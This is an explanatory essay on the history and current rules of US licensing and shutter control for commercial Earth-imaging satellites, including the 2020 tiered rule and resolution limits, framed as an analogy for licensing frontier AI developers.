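# Licensing conditions and shutter control: from private Earth-imaging satellites to frontier AI developers

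## How private Earth-imaging firms came to be licensed

Commercial Earth-imaging companies photograph the ground from their own satellites and sell the pictures. An American company needs a federal licence to operate such a satellite, and it must accept the licence's conditions, which are duties and limits on how it operates. The government can also order the company to temporarily stop or limit its imaging or sales, a power called shutter control. This system developed between 1984 and 2000 out of a failed privatisation, two acts of Congress and a presidential directive.

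### What an imaging satellite sells

Most imaging satellites are in effect digital cameras orbiting a few hundred kilometres above the Earth. The industry calls its work remote sensing, which here means collecting data from orbit that a computer can turn into images of the Earth's surface. *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (Rowberg, 2002), a primer for the US Congress, described the usual method, in which sensors detect sunlight reflected from the ground and the satellite transmits the data to a ground station. Panchromatic sensors produce black-and-white images. Multispectral sensors divide the light into bands, some of them infrared. Vegetation, water and rock each reflect a different mix of these bands, so a buyer can use the images to check the health of a crop or trace a geological fault. A few satellites carry radar instead, which works at night and through cloud.

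Buyers of satellite images compare detail first. The usual measure is ground sample distance (GSD), the width on the ground of one image pixel, in metres, so a smaller number means finer detail. The US government's Landsat satellites of the 1980s had a GSD of 30 metres, so a house could fit inside a single pixel. At a GSD of one metre, 900 pixels cover the same area. According to CRISP, a remote sensing centre in Singapore, one-metre imagery can show objects down to about a metre square, which is too coarse to show individual people.

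Speed also matters, because a year-old picture may be good enough for a mapmaker but usually not for an army. *Recent Developments for Optical Earth Observation in the United States* (Fritz, 1995) surveyed the first companies to plan such satellites and found that all three promised delivery within a day or two, and two of them in as little as 15 minutes.

Samuel Berger, President Clinton's deputy national security adviser, named farmers, city planners, news organisations, oil companies and tax authorities as possible customers in the memo he attached to the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994), the directive that opened the market. Military users also wanted such images. During the Gulf War, as Rowberg recounts, Landsat and its French rival SPOT tracked burning Kuwaiti oil fields and other events of military interest. A decade later, news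 media printed images of the September 11 attacks from a commercial satellite that American forces were also using in Afghanistan.

The fear behind the licensing system was that an enemy would use commercial images to plan attacks. Thompson (2007), in *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007*, described the standard scenario: Iran buys a very sharp image of an American base in Qatar, picks out the command buildings and aims missiles at them. The image needs no alteration for this purpose, which makes satellite imaging a dual-use capability, meaning one with both civilian and military or harmful uses. Peter Teets, an executive at the aerospace company Martin Marietta, used the term favorably in 1993, when he told senators that selling information gathered from space was "a perfect example of dual use technology".

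### A treaty duty and a failed sale

Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty* (NTI's copy) made each state responsible for its national activities in space, including private ones, well before any company had a camera in orbit. It requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities but leaves the form of authorization open. The United States chose a licence issued by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Department of Commerce. NOAA cites Article VI as its starting point in its current rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020).

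The first American attempt at a private imaging business was built on a government programme, Landsat. NASA had launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972 as an experiment, and by the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted the programme off the federal budget. It went ahead with privatisation even though three studies that the Commerce Department commissioned in 1983 advised against it. According to Thompson, two of the studies projected that sales could not support an independent private system until well into the twenty-first century.

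The U.S. *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984* kept the existing satellites in public ownership and directed the Department of Commerce to hire a contractor to market their images. The contractor had to offer its data to all buyers on equal terms, with no exclusive sales and with volume discounts no larger than the resulting cost savings. EOSAT, a joint venture of aerospace companies, won the contract.

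According to NASA's history of *Landsat 5*, NOAA and then EOSAT raised the price of an image from $650 to $3,700 and then to $4,400. Nobody else sold anything comparable, but the increases drove many users to free, much coarser pictures from weather satellites. NASA Earth Observatory describes the customers who stayed as mainly the military and the oil and mining companies. EOSAT had little reason to photograph places for which it had no buyer, so the archive has permanent gaps. In 1986 France ended the monopoly by launching SPOT, with a GSD of 10 metres. By 1989 NOAA had run out of operating money and told EOSAT to switch off the Landsat satellites, but protests from Congress and data users, along with the vice president's intervention, kept them running.

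The same 1984 Act contained a second scheme, which drew far less attention. It required anyone who wanted to operate a private imaging satellite to get a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. A licensee had to protect national security, let the Secretary inspect its equipment, facilities and financial records, and sell its basic data to all buyers on equal terms. No private system was in orbit when Congress replaced the Act in 1992.

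### The 1992 Act

In the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*, the U.S. Congress conceded that Landsat could not become fully commercial "within the foreseeable future" and returned the programme to government control. Congress kept licensing for private satellites and eased the terms.

Most accounts date American licensing from this law. Thompson objects that the power to license goes back to 1984 and that the wording of the two acts is nearly identical. He attributes the lack of demand for licences in the 1980s to the absence of a market and of mapping software that could use the images. He is right about the origin of the power, since the authorising clause barely changed, but the conditions changed in ways a business would notice. Congress replaced the general duty to sell data to everyone on equal terms with a narrower duty to offer each country's government the data on its own territory,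 on reasonable terms. The general duty remained only for data that the Secretary designated, chiefly from systems built with public money. Congress also removed inspection of the company's premises and books from the list of licence conditions, though the Secretary could still investigate and issue subpoenas. The 1984 Act had let the Secretary end a licensee's operations by notice, whereas the new one required the Secretary to seek an order from a federal court. Fines stayed at up to $10,000 for each day of violation.

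President Bush (1992), in his *Statement on Signing the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act*, promised fewer restrictions on privately gathered data and quicker licensing. But the security departments kept strong influence. Under the Act, the Secretary of Defense determines which conditions national security requires, the Secretary of State determines which conditions international obligations require, and both send their determinations to Commerce.

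The first licence came quickly, in January 1993, when WorldView Imaging, a Californian start-up, got permission for satellites with a ground sample distance (GSD) of three metres. Then the process stalled. That November, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held a hearing, *Commercial Imagery* (1993), at which it heard from defense contractors whose Cold War orders were drying up. One cited a survey showing that half the jobs in their part of the industry had disappeared since the late 1980s. The chairman, Dennis DeConcini, complained that the government had issued no new licences since the committee's closed session in June, and that a major foreign customer was tired of waiting and looking at other sellers. Teets, one of the industry witnesses, asked the government to define its security concerns "in advance, not on an ad-hoc, decide-as-you-go basis", so that a company would know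 what it could sell and to whom. He did not ask for an end to restrictions.

Senator Bob Kerrey argued for letting the firms go ahead on security grounds. He said that a healthy industry protects an intelligence service, as secrecy does, and that commercial sales would pay for research that taxpayers would otherwise have to fund. In testimony titled *The Regulation of Commercial Remote Sensing Systems*, the RAND analyst Pace (1994) advised the government to keep restricting exports of satellites and satellite technology, with rare exceptions, while promoting private systems that stayed subject to American law. A foreign customer who buys pictures from an American company depends on a supplier that Washington can regulate, while one who buys a satellite does not unless the sale carries conditions.

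### The directive of March 1994

Clinton's directive, PDD-23, adopted most of this. Berger told the president that the government's practice until then had been to refuse exports of advanced imaging satellites and "to not encourage" private American systems that would sell high-quality images. He gave three reasons for changing course. Businesses had found uses for the images. Russia, France, China and Japan already had space industries, and Israel, India and others were close behind. And as the technology spread, fewer intelligence methods were still worth hiding. The Commerce Department expected a market of $5 billion to $15 billion by the turn of the century.

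The companies got a presumption of approval for any system whose performance was already available or planned on the world market. In return, the White House attached conditions to every licence. A company had to keep a year's record of its tasking (the instructions that tell a satellite what to photograph) and let the government inspect it. It needed approval to change how the satellite operated, and it had to notify the government of significant deals with new foreign customers. The government also had to approve its encryption, and the satellite had to send down data in a format the government could read in a crisis.

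The seventh condition was an emergency power that let the Secretary of Commerce require the company to limit what it collected or distributed, as far as the situation demanded. It applied when the Secretary of Defense saw a threat to national security, or the Secretary of State saw a threat to international obligations or foreign policy. The whole system rests on a bargain in which the firm gets access to a market and, in return, the state can set conditions, inspect the firm's records and interrupt its business.

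White House staff sent the directive forward on 3 March but withdrew it when first State and then Defense objected. Berger settled the remaining points with John Deutch of the Defense Department the night before Clinton signed it on 9 March. A late addition let cabinet secretaries who disagreed about an interruption appeal to the president. The departments still disagreed over whether Commerce could issue a licence, or let a company use one, after Defense or State had determined what security or foreign policy required. Berger wrote in his memo that the directive was not meant to resolve that dispute.

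The policy on technology exports closely followed Pace's logic. The classified text explains that the United States would restrict sensitive components because helping other countries "to attain autonomous capabilities" was against its security interests. The White House's public fact sheet, *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, includes the restriction but not the reason.

### Ikonos

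One-metre licences followed within weeks. According to Fritz's chronology, Lockheed received one in April 1994, a consortium named Eyeglass in May and the Ball Corporation in September. The directive did not specify a resolution. Penn State's course text *Early Space Imaging Systems* attributes the one-metre level to foreign competition, since Russian images with two-metre resolution were already on sale. But the Russian images were shot on film that returned to Earth in capsules, was developed in Moscow and was then scanned in the United States. They were a poor substitute for same-day digital images when tracking an army's movements.

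That difference helps to explain why Berger could cite coming foreign competition as a reason to open the market, while NOAA, looking back in 2020, judged that the early restrictions had worked because there was so little of it. Both can be true of the 1990s, when foreign rivals were close enough to worry the industry's supporters but could not yet sell customers what American licences withheld.

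Getting a satellite into orbit took longer than getting a licence. EarthWatch, formed when WorldView merged with Ball's imaging business, launched EarlyBird in December 1997 and lost it after about three days. Lockheed's venture had become a separate company, Space Imaging, whose first Ikonos satellite failed to reach orbit on 27 April 1999. The company launched an identical satellite on 24 September. ESA's *IKONOS-2 Overview* describes this satellite as the first to collect publicly available images at one-metre resolution, and dates the first sales to 1 January 2000. Soliday, a Space Imaging employee, wrote in *Successful IKONOS Launch Offers New Source of GIS Data* that viewers could make out individual trees, cars and houses in its first picture, taken six days after launch.

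NOAA published detailed regulations that July, and the industry disliked them. Company sources told Via Satellite that an interruption of unknown length was hard to fit into a business plan (*Remote Sensing Regulations Raise Concerns Among Industry Players*). A broadcasters' association called the emergency power unconstitutional.

The market also developed more slowly than the government had forecast. Rowberg reported that at the start of 2002 the American industry had yet to make a profit and still depended largely on federal purchases. This changed the bargain in practice, because the government that could interrupt a company's sales was also the customer it most needed. The industry grew later. NOAA counted no private imaging satellites anywhere in 1992. By 2020, 51 licensees held 73 active American licences, and more than 40 other countries had their own imaging systems.

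### The same bargain and AI

Officials and researchers now discuss this bargain for artificial intelligence, another dual-use technology in which private companies do much of the leading work. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can change or end a user's access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

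## What a US imaging licence requires

The Commerce Department licenses American imaging companies under a rule that NOAA issued in May 2020 to replace its 2006 regulations. The rule is Part 960 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As of 6 August 2026, NOAA had not amended the sections that set out who must apply, how soon the department must answer, and what it can demand afterwards.

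### Who needs a licence

Any "U.S. person" needs a licence to operate a private imaging satellite, wherever it is controlled from. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, and companies and other bodies organised under American law. An American firm cannot avoid the requirement by working through a subsidiary. A foreigner also needs a licence to operate such a satellite from inside the United States.

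Low-resolution satellites need a licence too. When a commenter asked for an exemption for them, NOAA answered in 2019 that Congress had given it no power to grant one. Universities therefore also need licences. The Office of Space Commerce, which handles the licences, counted 21 academic licensees and 54 in industry in its *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024). The rule exempts instruments whose main purpose is technical, such as the star trackers that a satellite uses to work out its orientation. A camera built to photograph other satellites usually needs a licence because it could also photograph the ground.

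The camera, the spacecraft and the ground station may belong to three different companies. The rule makes the operator responsible, and defines it as whoever has the final say over what data the instrument collects and can put that decision into effect. NOAA gives the example of a company whose camera rides on another firm's spacecraft. The camera's owner needs the licence because it decides what to photograph, while the spacecraft's owner only relays commands and data and needs none. The licensee must ensure that its contractors follow the licence conditions, and may not use a contractor that won't. Identifying the operator has become harder, and the Office of Space Commerce listed hosted cameras and "virtual operations" among its continuing difficulties in 2024.

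Nearly all of the rule concerns "unenhanced data", meaning a sensor's raw output and basic images corrected for distortion. The government regulates the companies that take the pictures, but mostly not the much larger group that interprets them. For example, a firm that buys such images and counts the ships in a harbour needs no licence.

### Sixty days to an answer

An applicant must describe its owners, satellites, orbits, sensors and ground stations, and show how it calculated its finest expected resolution. Every answer counts as a "material fact", and a licensee must get approval before changing any that are written into its licence.

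The list does not include customers. NOAA explains that a licensee can contract to sell images to a foreign government through a cloud service without telling Commerce. It needs approval only to send the data directly from the satellite to a ground station that its licence does not name. The 1994 directive had companies report significant deals with new foreign customers. The 2020 rule dropped that approach, so a company can choose its own buyers within the limits of other American law.

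Once an application is submitted, Commerce has seven days to consult the Defense and State departments and decide whether the application is complete. It has seven more days to assign the satellite to one of three tiers, which determine how strict the licence will be. It must grant or refuse the licence within 60 days of declaring the application complete. If it misses that deadline, the applicant can demand the licence, and Commerce must grant it within three days unless it has evidence for a refusal or both sides agree to more time.

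Commerce's decision depends only on whether the applicant will obey the law and the licence. It must presume so unless it has "specific, credible evidence to the contrary". In the commentary it published with the rule, NOAA explains that Commerce therefore cannot refuse a licence because of what the satellite can do, or because it judges the satellite a risk to national security, though security concerns can affect the licence's conditions.

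Commerce has mostly kept to the timetable. By early October 2024 it had issued 11 new licences that year, 10 of them within 60 days. But the 60 days begin only when the application is complete, so these figures exclude the informal consultation beforehand. The rule sets no limit on that consultation, and companies told the Office of Space Commerce that it was opaque and unpredictable in length.

### From risk to availability

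Under the 2006 rules, officials from several agencies set a licence's conditions without public comment, and the applicant learned what they were when the licence arrived. Commerce could also add conditions later. Satellites whose images were judged more dangerous got more restrictive licences.

By 2018 Commerce thought this was failing and asked the public for ideas. The nine detailed responses favoured scaling the rules to each satellite's risk. In May 2019 NOAA proposed to do so, and to publish the criteria for "low-risk" and "high-risk" satellites together with the conditions for each. To count as low-risk, a satellite could produce images no sharper than those from the government's own Landsat, and had to meet several other tests. Commerce estimated that about 40 percent of existing licensees would qualify, most of them educational institutions. It expected to write individual conditions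 for fewer than a fifth of applicants, those whose satellites were both high-risk and of a new kind.

The industry had liked the idea of risk categories but objected when it saw where Commerce drew the line. Commenters pointed out that almost every commercial satellite would fall into the high-risk group, and that conditions written into a regulation would be hard to remove. Many thought the proposal could set the industry back, perhaps by decades. Several commenters and Commerce's advisory committee on remote sensing suggested sorting satellites by whether somebody else already supplied the same data, and Commerce accepted the suggestion.

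NOAA justified the change with figures on foreign competition. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and more than 250 foreign systems had started work or entered planning since 2006, not counting any secret ones. The American and foreign counts are not exactly comparable, because one American licence can cover a whole fleet of satellites and the foreign count includes some systems that were only planned. Even so, the number of foreign systems, none of which NOAA could restrict, had grown from a few dozen to several hundred.

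Radar satellites were the agency's main example of what had gone wrong. American licences kept radar companies to a resolution of half a metre, while some foreign competitors sold images about twice as fine. Commerce could have relaxed the limit to match, but American companies would then have been, in NOAA's phrase, "no better than tied for first place", and a foreign company could then have sold even finer images. American forces had to protect themselves from the foreign radar whatever the American companies did.

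The agency then applied all three sets of rules to a hypothetical radar company. Under the 2006 rules, the company waits up to 120 days, or longer if the government wants more time. Its licence then limits its resolution and where it can send data, possibly without warning. Under the 2019 proposal, it would have known from the start that radar made it high-risk. It could have read the radar conditions in advance and would have had its licence in 90 days, but the conditions would still have applied. Under the 2020 rule, it gets an answer in 60 days and probably faces no permanent limit on its radar. It must be ready to obey an emergency order if only American licensees sell comparable images, but not if a foreign company sells them too.

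The 2019 proposal would have fixed the secrecy and much of the delay, which were real complaints, but only the 2020 rule changed what an established type of satellite was allowed to do. It also required Commerce to replace existing licences with new ones on the new terms, so the old operating limits no longer applied to companies with satellites already in orbit.

### The three tiers

| Tier | Who already supplies substantially the same data | What the licence contains |
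|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Someone outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | Nine standard conditions |
| Tier 2 | US licensees only | The nine conditions, a duty to obey emergency orders, and limits on photographing other satellites |
| Tier 3 | Nobody | Everything in Tier 2, plus temporary conditions where Defense or State requires them |

The reasoning is that a buyer turned away by an American company will go to a foreign seller if one offers a substitute. The restriction then loses the American company a sale without keeping the picture from anyone. If every possible seller holds an American licence, an order to all of them can cut off the supply worldwide. If nobody has sold such data before, the government has probably not yet worked out how to guard against it, so it has a reason to ask for time.

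Much then depends on two definitions. Data is "available" if someone other than a government can obtain it readily and consistently. NOAA has ordinary open-market sales in mind, but free data also counts, including images from the European Union's Sentinel satellites. Data is "substantially the same" if it would serve as a market substitute. Commerce compares sharpness, the bands of light recorded, the time of day, how often the satellite returns to a place and how much ground it covers, along with any restrictions that foreign governments impose. It judges a satellite by its best technical performance, so a company that plans to sell five-metre images from a camera capable of one metre gets the tier for one metre.

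A company's tier can fall while it holds a licence, but it can rise only if the company asks for a change. Suppose only American licensees offer a certain kind of infrared image, which puts them in Tier 2. When a foreign company starts selling the same kind of image, Commerce moves the licensees to Tier 1 and their duty to obey emergency orders ends. If the foreign company later shuts down, the Americans stay in Tier 1. NOAA considered this case and chose the result so that adjustments would only reduce a company's burden.

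Risk can still affect a satellite's tier. Defense or State can object to a tier if an official of at least assistant secretary rank signs the objection, and can then appeal through a dispute procedure that the departments agreed in 2017. Under the commentary, they can raise security or foreign policy concerns that the availability test leaves out. A department could therefore push a satellite into a stricter tier than that test would give it, but only at the application stage.

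The nine standard conditions are mild, and most of them repeat what Congress requires. A licensee must offer images of a country's territory to that country's government on reasonable terms, as under the 1992 Act. It must report launches, disposals, serious malfunctions and insolvency within seven days. It must withhold images of Israel that are sharper than those already on commercial sale. Another condition obliges the company to operate so as to preserve national security, but only "as articulated in the other conditions", which in Tier 1 hardly affect the satellite's daily work.

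Tier 2 licensees must be ready at all times for a limited-operations directive, the formal order behind shutter control. They must name a contact person and a substitute. As soon as a directive arrives, they must be able to encrypt their commands and the affected images, and to detect and keep out intruders. An inspector can ask for a demonstration when there is no emergency, and a company that fails it has breached its licence. NOAA understood that some systems cannot switch encryption on and off, and expected their operators to encrypt all the time.

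Under the other condition added in Tier 2, a licensee that wants a detailed picture of somebody else's satellite needs the owner's written consent and must give Commerce five days' notice. Commerce promised in 2020 to reconsider this condition after about two years, but it was still in the rule in August 2026.

### Temporary conditions on a new capability

For a satellite in Tier 3, Defense and State have 21 days to tell Commerce what extra conditions they need and for how long. Commerce then tries to write the least restrictive version, in consultation with the company. It must consider six questions:

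1. Is the risk specific and compelling?
2. Would the condition be effective against it?
3. Does the condition cover only data that no one else supplies, in the United States or abroad?
4. Is the government unable, for now, to reduce the risk without the condition?
5. Has the government no less restrictive way to deal with the risk?
6. Could the company reduce the risk by doing something else?

The sixth question gives an inventive company a way out. It might change its design or its business plan and avoid the condition altogether.

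The department that wants a restriction ordinarily decides whether it meets these tests, which NOAA describes as stringent in its commentary. The next paragraph of the rule requires Commerce to accept Defense's or State's determinations on the six points as final. Commerce still decides whether the condition is lawful and, if it is, includes it in the licence. Any of the three departments can take an objection to the dispute procedure.

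The time limit does more to protect the company. A temporary condition initially lasts at most one year, counted from the day the company first delivers data good enough for the government to evaluate the new capability, so construction and launch delays do not use up the government's time. If Defense or State gets comparable data elsewhere sooner, the year starts then. Commerce can extend the condition twice, by up to a year each time, for a maximum of three years. For each extension, the department must show that the six considerations still justify the condition, and the company must have had 60 days' notice.

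Only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can request an extension beyond three years, and neither can delegate the request. The rule doesn't limit how many times they can ask, so a condition could in theory last indefinitely. The safeguard is that it is inconvenient to involve a cabinet member in a decision about one company's satellite. NOAA said it wanted to avoid permanent restrictions because they would encourage foreign companies to develop the same technology.

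The temporary condition is meant to give the armed forces and other agencies time to adapt. When it expires, the company can use its satellite fully, and the government should have learned to protect itself from a technology that foreigners will probably acquire. If the condition forbids the company to release the new data, that data is not yet available to anyone, so a rival that arrives during the waiting period also goes into Tier 3. Both companies move to Tier 2 once the data reaches the market.

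### Inspections, penalties and appeals

After Commerce has issued a licence, it cannot add conditions except at the licensee's request or through enforcement proceedings. Companies had complained that the old power to add them damaged individual businesses and frightened investors, who could fund a satellite only for the government to change what the company could sell. In 2019, NOAA had proposed keeping the power for high-risk satellites. Only the regulation bans new conditions, since the 1992 Act still provides for compensation from the Defense Department when Commerce requires a technical change. Commerce could therefore repeal the ban after giving notice and taking comments.

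Supervision is light. Commerce can inspect any part of the system at 48 hours' notice without suspecting a violation, or immediately during an emergency order. Commercial data centres that only store the images fall outside the definition of the system, so inspectors have no right to inspect them. By 15 October each year the company certifies that the material facts in its licence are still true, a requirement that replaced quarterly and annual audits. The standard conditions do not require the year-long record of a satellite's tasking that the 1994 directive made a condition of every licence.

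The basic penalty is still the 1992 Act's fine of up to $10,000 a day, now in the U.S. Code's *Administrative authority of Secretary* (2010). *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024), in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), raised the maximum to $14,432 a day from January 2025. A company that broke its licence every day for a year would owe at most about $5.3 million, and a large imaging company could absorb fines at that rate for some time. The same list allows fines of $302,161 for one violation of the Northern Pacific Halibut Act and $374,474 for one violation of the main export control law.

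Losing the licence is the more serious threat, but it requires an order from a federal judge. The order can also stop operations immediately. The company must have substantially failed to comply with the Act, with its licence, or with the "international obligations or national security concerns of the United States". That last phrase is broad enough that the government might try to use it against a Tier 1 company that had broken no specific condition, but it would have to persuade the judge. Commerce can also seize equipment or records with a warrant.

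A company has 21 days to appeal against a refusal, a missed deadline, a condition or its tier. It must show that Commerce acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, or made a clear factual error. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary of Commerce makes a recommendation, the Secretary decides, and the company can then go to court. The company cannot contest military or foreign affairs judgements in the administrative appeal. NOAA explains that a company with a temporary condition could argue that Commerce skipped a step or ignored one of the six questions, but could not contest the military reason for the condition, which is the point a company would most want to argue.

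### Dangerous images that anyone can buy

Once a single foreign company sells the same images, an American company is free from almost every security condition. A picture sharp enough to aim a missile is no safer when a second company sells it, and critics of the availability test can fairly say that it stops regulating images once they are common, which may be when an enemy is most likely to use them. NOAA does not deny the danger, but answers that Commerce "cannot prevent the harm" when the same data is on sale elsewhere, and that the government should put its effort into protecting itself from all satellites, including foreign ones.

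This answer is convincing as an argument against permanent limits. An enemy with months to prepare can find another seller, and a standing limit on American companies sends their best customers to foreign rivals. The agency adds that strict licences "arguably" led some operators to set up overseas, beyond the reach of any American order, but it names no company. The growth in foreign systems doesn't show that this happened, because other countries had their own reasons to build satellites, but the case against permanent limits doesn't depend on this claim.

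The answer is weaker for emergencies, where NOAA wrote only that an order to American companies would be "less effective" if foreign satellites could keep working. Such an order could still help in a war that lasts weeks, because an army that loses most of its suppliers may wait longer for each picture, and a foreign company that sells freely to mapmakers may refuse to sell to a belligerent. The availability test depends only on whether the open market offers the data, not on whether a particular enemy could buy it. Commerce can take account of a foreign competitor's small capacity or its government's restrictions when it first assigns a tier, but it cannot move the American company back up if that competitor fails or a foreign government tightens its rules during a crisis.

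Commerce could have separated the two problems by freeing Tier 1 companies from everyday limits while still requiring them to obey short emergency orders. The companies would have had to stay ready for an order, but Commerce would have kept a tool for cases where even a partial blackout helps. A regulator that borrowed the availability test for AI models would face the same choice.

The best defence of the rule as written is that giving up control over ordinary satellites will, in the longer term, give the government more control over the best ones. If lighter regulation keeps American companies ahead of their rivals, more of them will sell products that no foreign company can match. Those companies belong in Tier 2, where emergency orders still apply and still work. The Office of Space Commerce recalled in 2024 that an early measure of success was having as many Tier 2 licences as possible.

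It is hard to say whether that has happened. The number of companies with licences rose from 42 to 54 between 2020 and 2024, but Commerce was issuing fewer new licences. The same briefing left open what trade-offs the rule had involved in practice and how it had affected industry, foreign partners and the national security agencies.

Congress has had little regular information about licensing since the law's requirement for an annual report expired on 30 September 2020, ten weeks after the new rule took effect. *H. R. 1325* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which the House passed that March, would revive the report until 2030 and add a list of applications and licences by tier, with the reason for each placement. It would also align the law's 120-day deadline with the current rule, as a supporter explained in the Congressional Record (2025). The bill reached the Senate the day after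 the House passed it, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists no further progress.

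## Limits on how much detail a satellite may show

Before 2020, American licences commonly limited how detailed an image a company could sell. These limits applied at all times, not only in emergencies, and had no expiry date. The Commerce Department has since lifted most of them, and the best-known limit still in force protects Israel rather than the United States.

### One number, mostly settled before launch

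A regulator can calculate how sharp a satellite's pictures will be from three figures. NOAA's *CRSRA Application Guide* (2026), the current form for licence applicants, asks for the detector's pixel width, the telescope's focal length and the lowest altitude at which the satellite can operate. The GSD is the pixel width multiplied by the altitude and divided by the focal length.

GeoEye-1, an American satellite that reached orbit in 2008, shows how well this works. According to eoPortal's *GeoEye-1 (OrbView-5)*, its black-and-white detector has pixels 8 micrometres wide, its focal length is 13.3 metres and its first orbit was 681 kilometres up:

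8 µm × 681 km ÷ 13.3 m = 0.41 m

That is the satellite's published GSD. In 2013 its owner raised the orbit to 770 kilometres, for which the same calculation gives 0.46 metres, again the published figure.

The telescope sets a second limit. Light spreads slightly as it passes through an opening, an effect called diffraction, so two points on the ground that are too close together merge into one blur. The smallest separation that a telescope can distinguish is roughly 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ aperture, where the aperture is the width of the main mirror. GeoEye-1's mirror is 1.1 metres across. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, the estimate is:

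1.22 × 0.55 µm × 681 km ÷ 1.1 m = 0.42 m

The detector and the mirror are therefore well matched, and much smaller pixels would have added little detail. A company that wants much finer images needs a wider mirror or a lower orbit. It has to choose the mirror years before its first sale and cannot replace it in space.

The regulator can also check the resolution by measuring an image. *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), a NOAA briefing, reports two independent measurements of each of 12 sample images from satellite companies and resellers. The measured resolution differed from the advertised resolution by about six centimetres on average.

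Small changes in GSD matter because pixels cover area. Halving the GSD puts four times as many pixels on the same object. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres, so the count rises quickly:

| GSD | Pixels on the car | Where the figure appears in US licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 | Limit for images of Israel until 2020 |
| 1 m | 8 | First one-metre licences, 1994 |
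| 0.5 m | 32 | Limit for most buyers of optical images until 2014 |
| 0.4 m | 51 | Limit for images of Israel from 2020 |
| 0.25 m | 130 | Optical limit approved in 2014 |

Eight pixels are enough to mark where a car-sized object is. With 130, the object has an outline.

GSD works less well for radar, so the application form has a much longer list of figures for radar companies to supply, including pulse bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023), a list of the best foreign systems, compares radar satellites by the information they gather, in bits per square metre of ground. The Finnish company ICEYE scored 115 and an Italian system scored 59, even though the Italian radar's resolution was about three times as fine in one of the two directions measured. NOAA treats two radars as comparable if their scores are within 25 percent of each other.

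### Half a metre for everyone but the government

GeoEye-1 could take 0.41-metre images, but its owner could sell them only to the US government. Other customers got a 0.5-metre version. *GeoEye-1 Instrument/Product Description* (2014), a manual from the satellite's operator, DigitalGlobe, instructed staff to resample the images for these buyers, which means recalculating them on a coarser grid. This reduced the number of pixels covering a car by about a third, from 48 to 32. The limit restricted what the company sold without changing the camera, so the government still got the sharper images and could allow their sale to others at any time.

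DigitalGlobe, which had merged with GeoEye, asked the Commerce Department to relax the limit in May 2013. Commerce consulted the Defense Department and intelligence officials, and the White House made the final decision. Approval came in June 2014, after 13 months instead of the usual 120 days (Clark, *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers*, 2014). DigitalGlobe could immediately sell the best images from its existing satellites. Starting six months after its next satellite, WorldView-3, became operational, it could also sell black-and-white images as fine as 0.25 metres and colour images as fine as one metre (Via Satellite, *US Department of Commerce Eases Restrictions for DigitalGlobe Imagery Offering*, 2014). The new 0.25-metre limit was finer than the 0.31 metres WorldView-3's designers were aiming for.

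The company's main foreign competitor, Airbus, was not yet ahead. Its two Pléiades satellites took images at 0.7 metres, which Airbus resampled to 0.5 metres. Resampling adds pixels but cannot add detail that the camera didn't record. The American company coarsened its images to the same advertised figure, so a buyer who compared only those figures would have missed the difference in detail.

DigitalGlobe therefore based its argument mostly on its rivals' plans. India had announced a satellite, Cartosat-3, with a GSD of 0.25 metres, and Japan was designing one with a GSD finer than 0.3 metres. The company's chief executive, Jeffrey Tarr, called the existing restrictions "outdated". Reuters reported that the change could open up $400 million of extra business for the company, in a story reproduced in *北米連携センター定期報告*, a bulletin of the Japanese research institute NICT.

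Commerce had loosened the optical limit because of a forecast of foreign competition, which took longer to arrive than predicted. Its licensee was ahead of its competitors at the start of this period. Airbus's next satellites, Pléiades Neo, offer 0.30-metre images but entered operations only in November and December 2021, more than seven years after the American approval. India launched Cartosat-3 with roughly the promised resolution, but NOAA did not count it as a commercial competitor because access to its data was "very constrained".

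### Radar companies wait longer

The Commerce Department was slower to relax its limit on radar images. In 2020, that limit was still half a metre, while foreign companies were selling radar images at 0.24 metres, a resolution that distinguishes about four times as many patches in each square metre of ground.

The May 2020 rule ended many of the old limits on radar, night-time and infrared imaging. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that much of the burden had moved "from commercial operators to the national security community" (*Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats*, 2020).

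But the most advanced American radar companies still faced limits. Because their products were new to the market, the Defense Department could ask for temporary conditions, and it insisted on a resolution cap for buyers other than the US government. Todd Master of Umbra, an American radar company, described the effect in Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing*. Until 2023, Umbra could not sell anyone the detailed data behind its images at a resolution finer than 25 centimetres. That was close to what foreign companies had been selling three years earlier.

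The cap was also hard to follow because radar resolution varies with the angle between the satellite and the ground, so some images accidentally came out slightly sharper than 25 centimetres. Umbra had to identify these images and withhold them from customers who wanted to analyse the raw signal. A fixed camera doesn't have this problem, since all its pictures from a given height have about the same detail.

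### Limits on how often

By 2021 the security agencies also worried about how often a satellite fleet could photograph the same place. A series of pictures taken through the day can show changes that a single sharp picture cannot, such as troops getting ready to leave a base. Unlike the width of a satellite's mirror, the time between pictures can shrink after licensing, as the company launches more satellites.

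Breaking Defense obtained the conditions that Commerce wrote for this case. They covered American fleets that could revisit a place more often than foreign competitors at a similar resolution, and applied only to places on a Persistent Imaging Location List. NOAA gave the list to licensees but did not publish it. Industry sources said it usually held 60 to 70 places around the world.

An operator could photograph a listed place as often as the best foreign system could. To do so more often, it had to send NOAA the coordinates and the start and stop times at least 48 hours ahead. It could then take images for up to 25 minutes in each of up to three one-hour periods in any 48 hours, for a total of at most 75 minutes.

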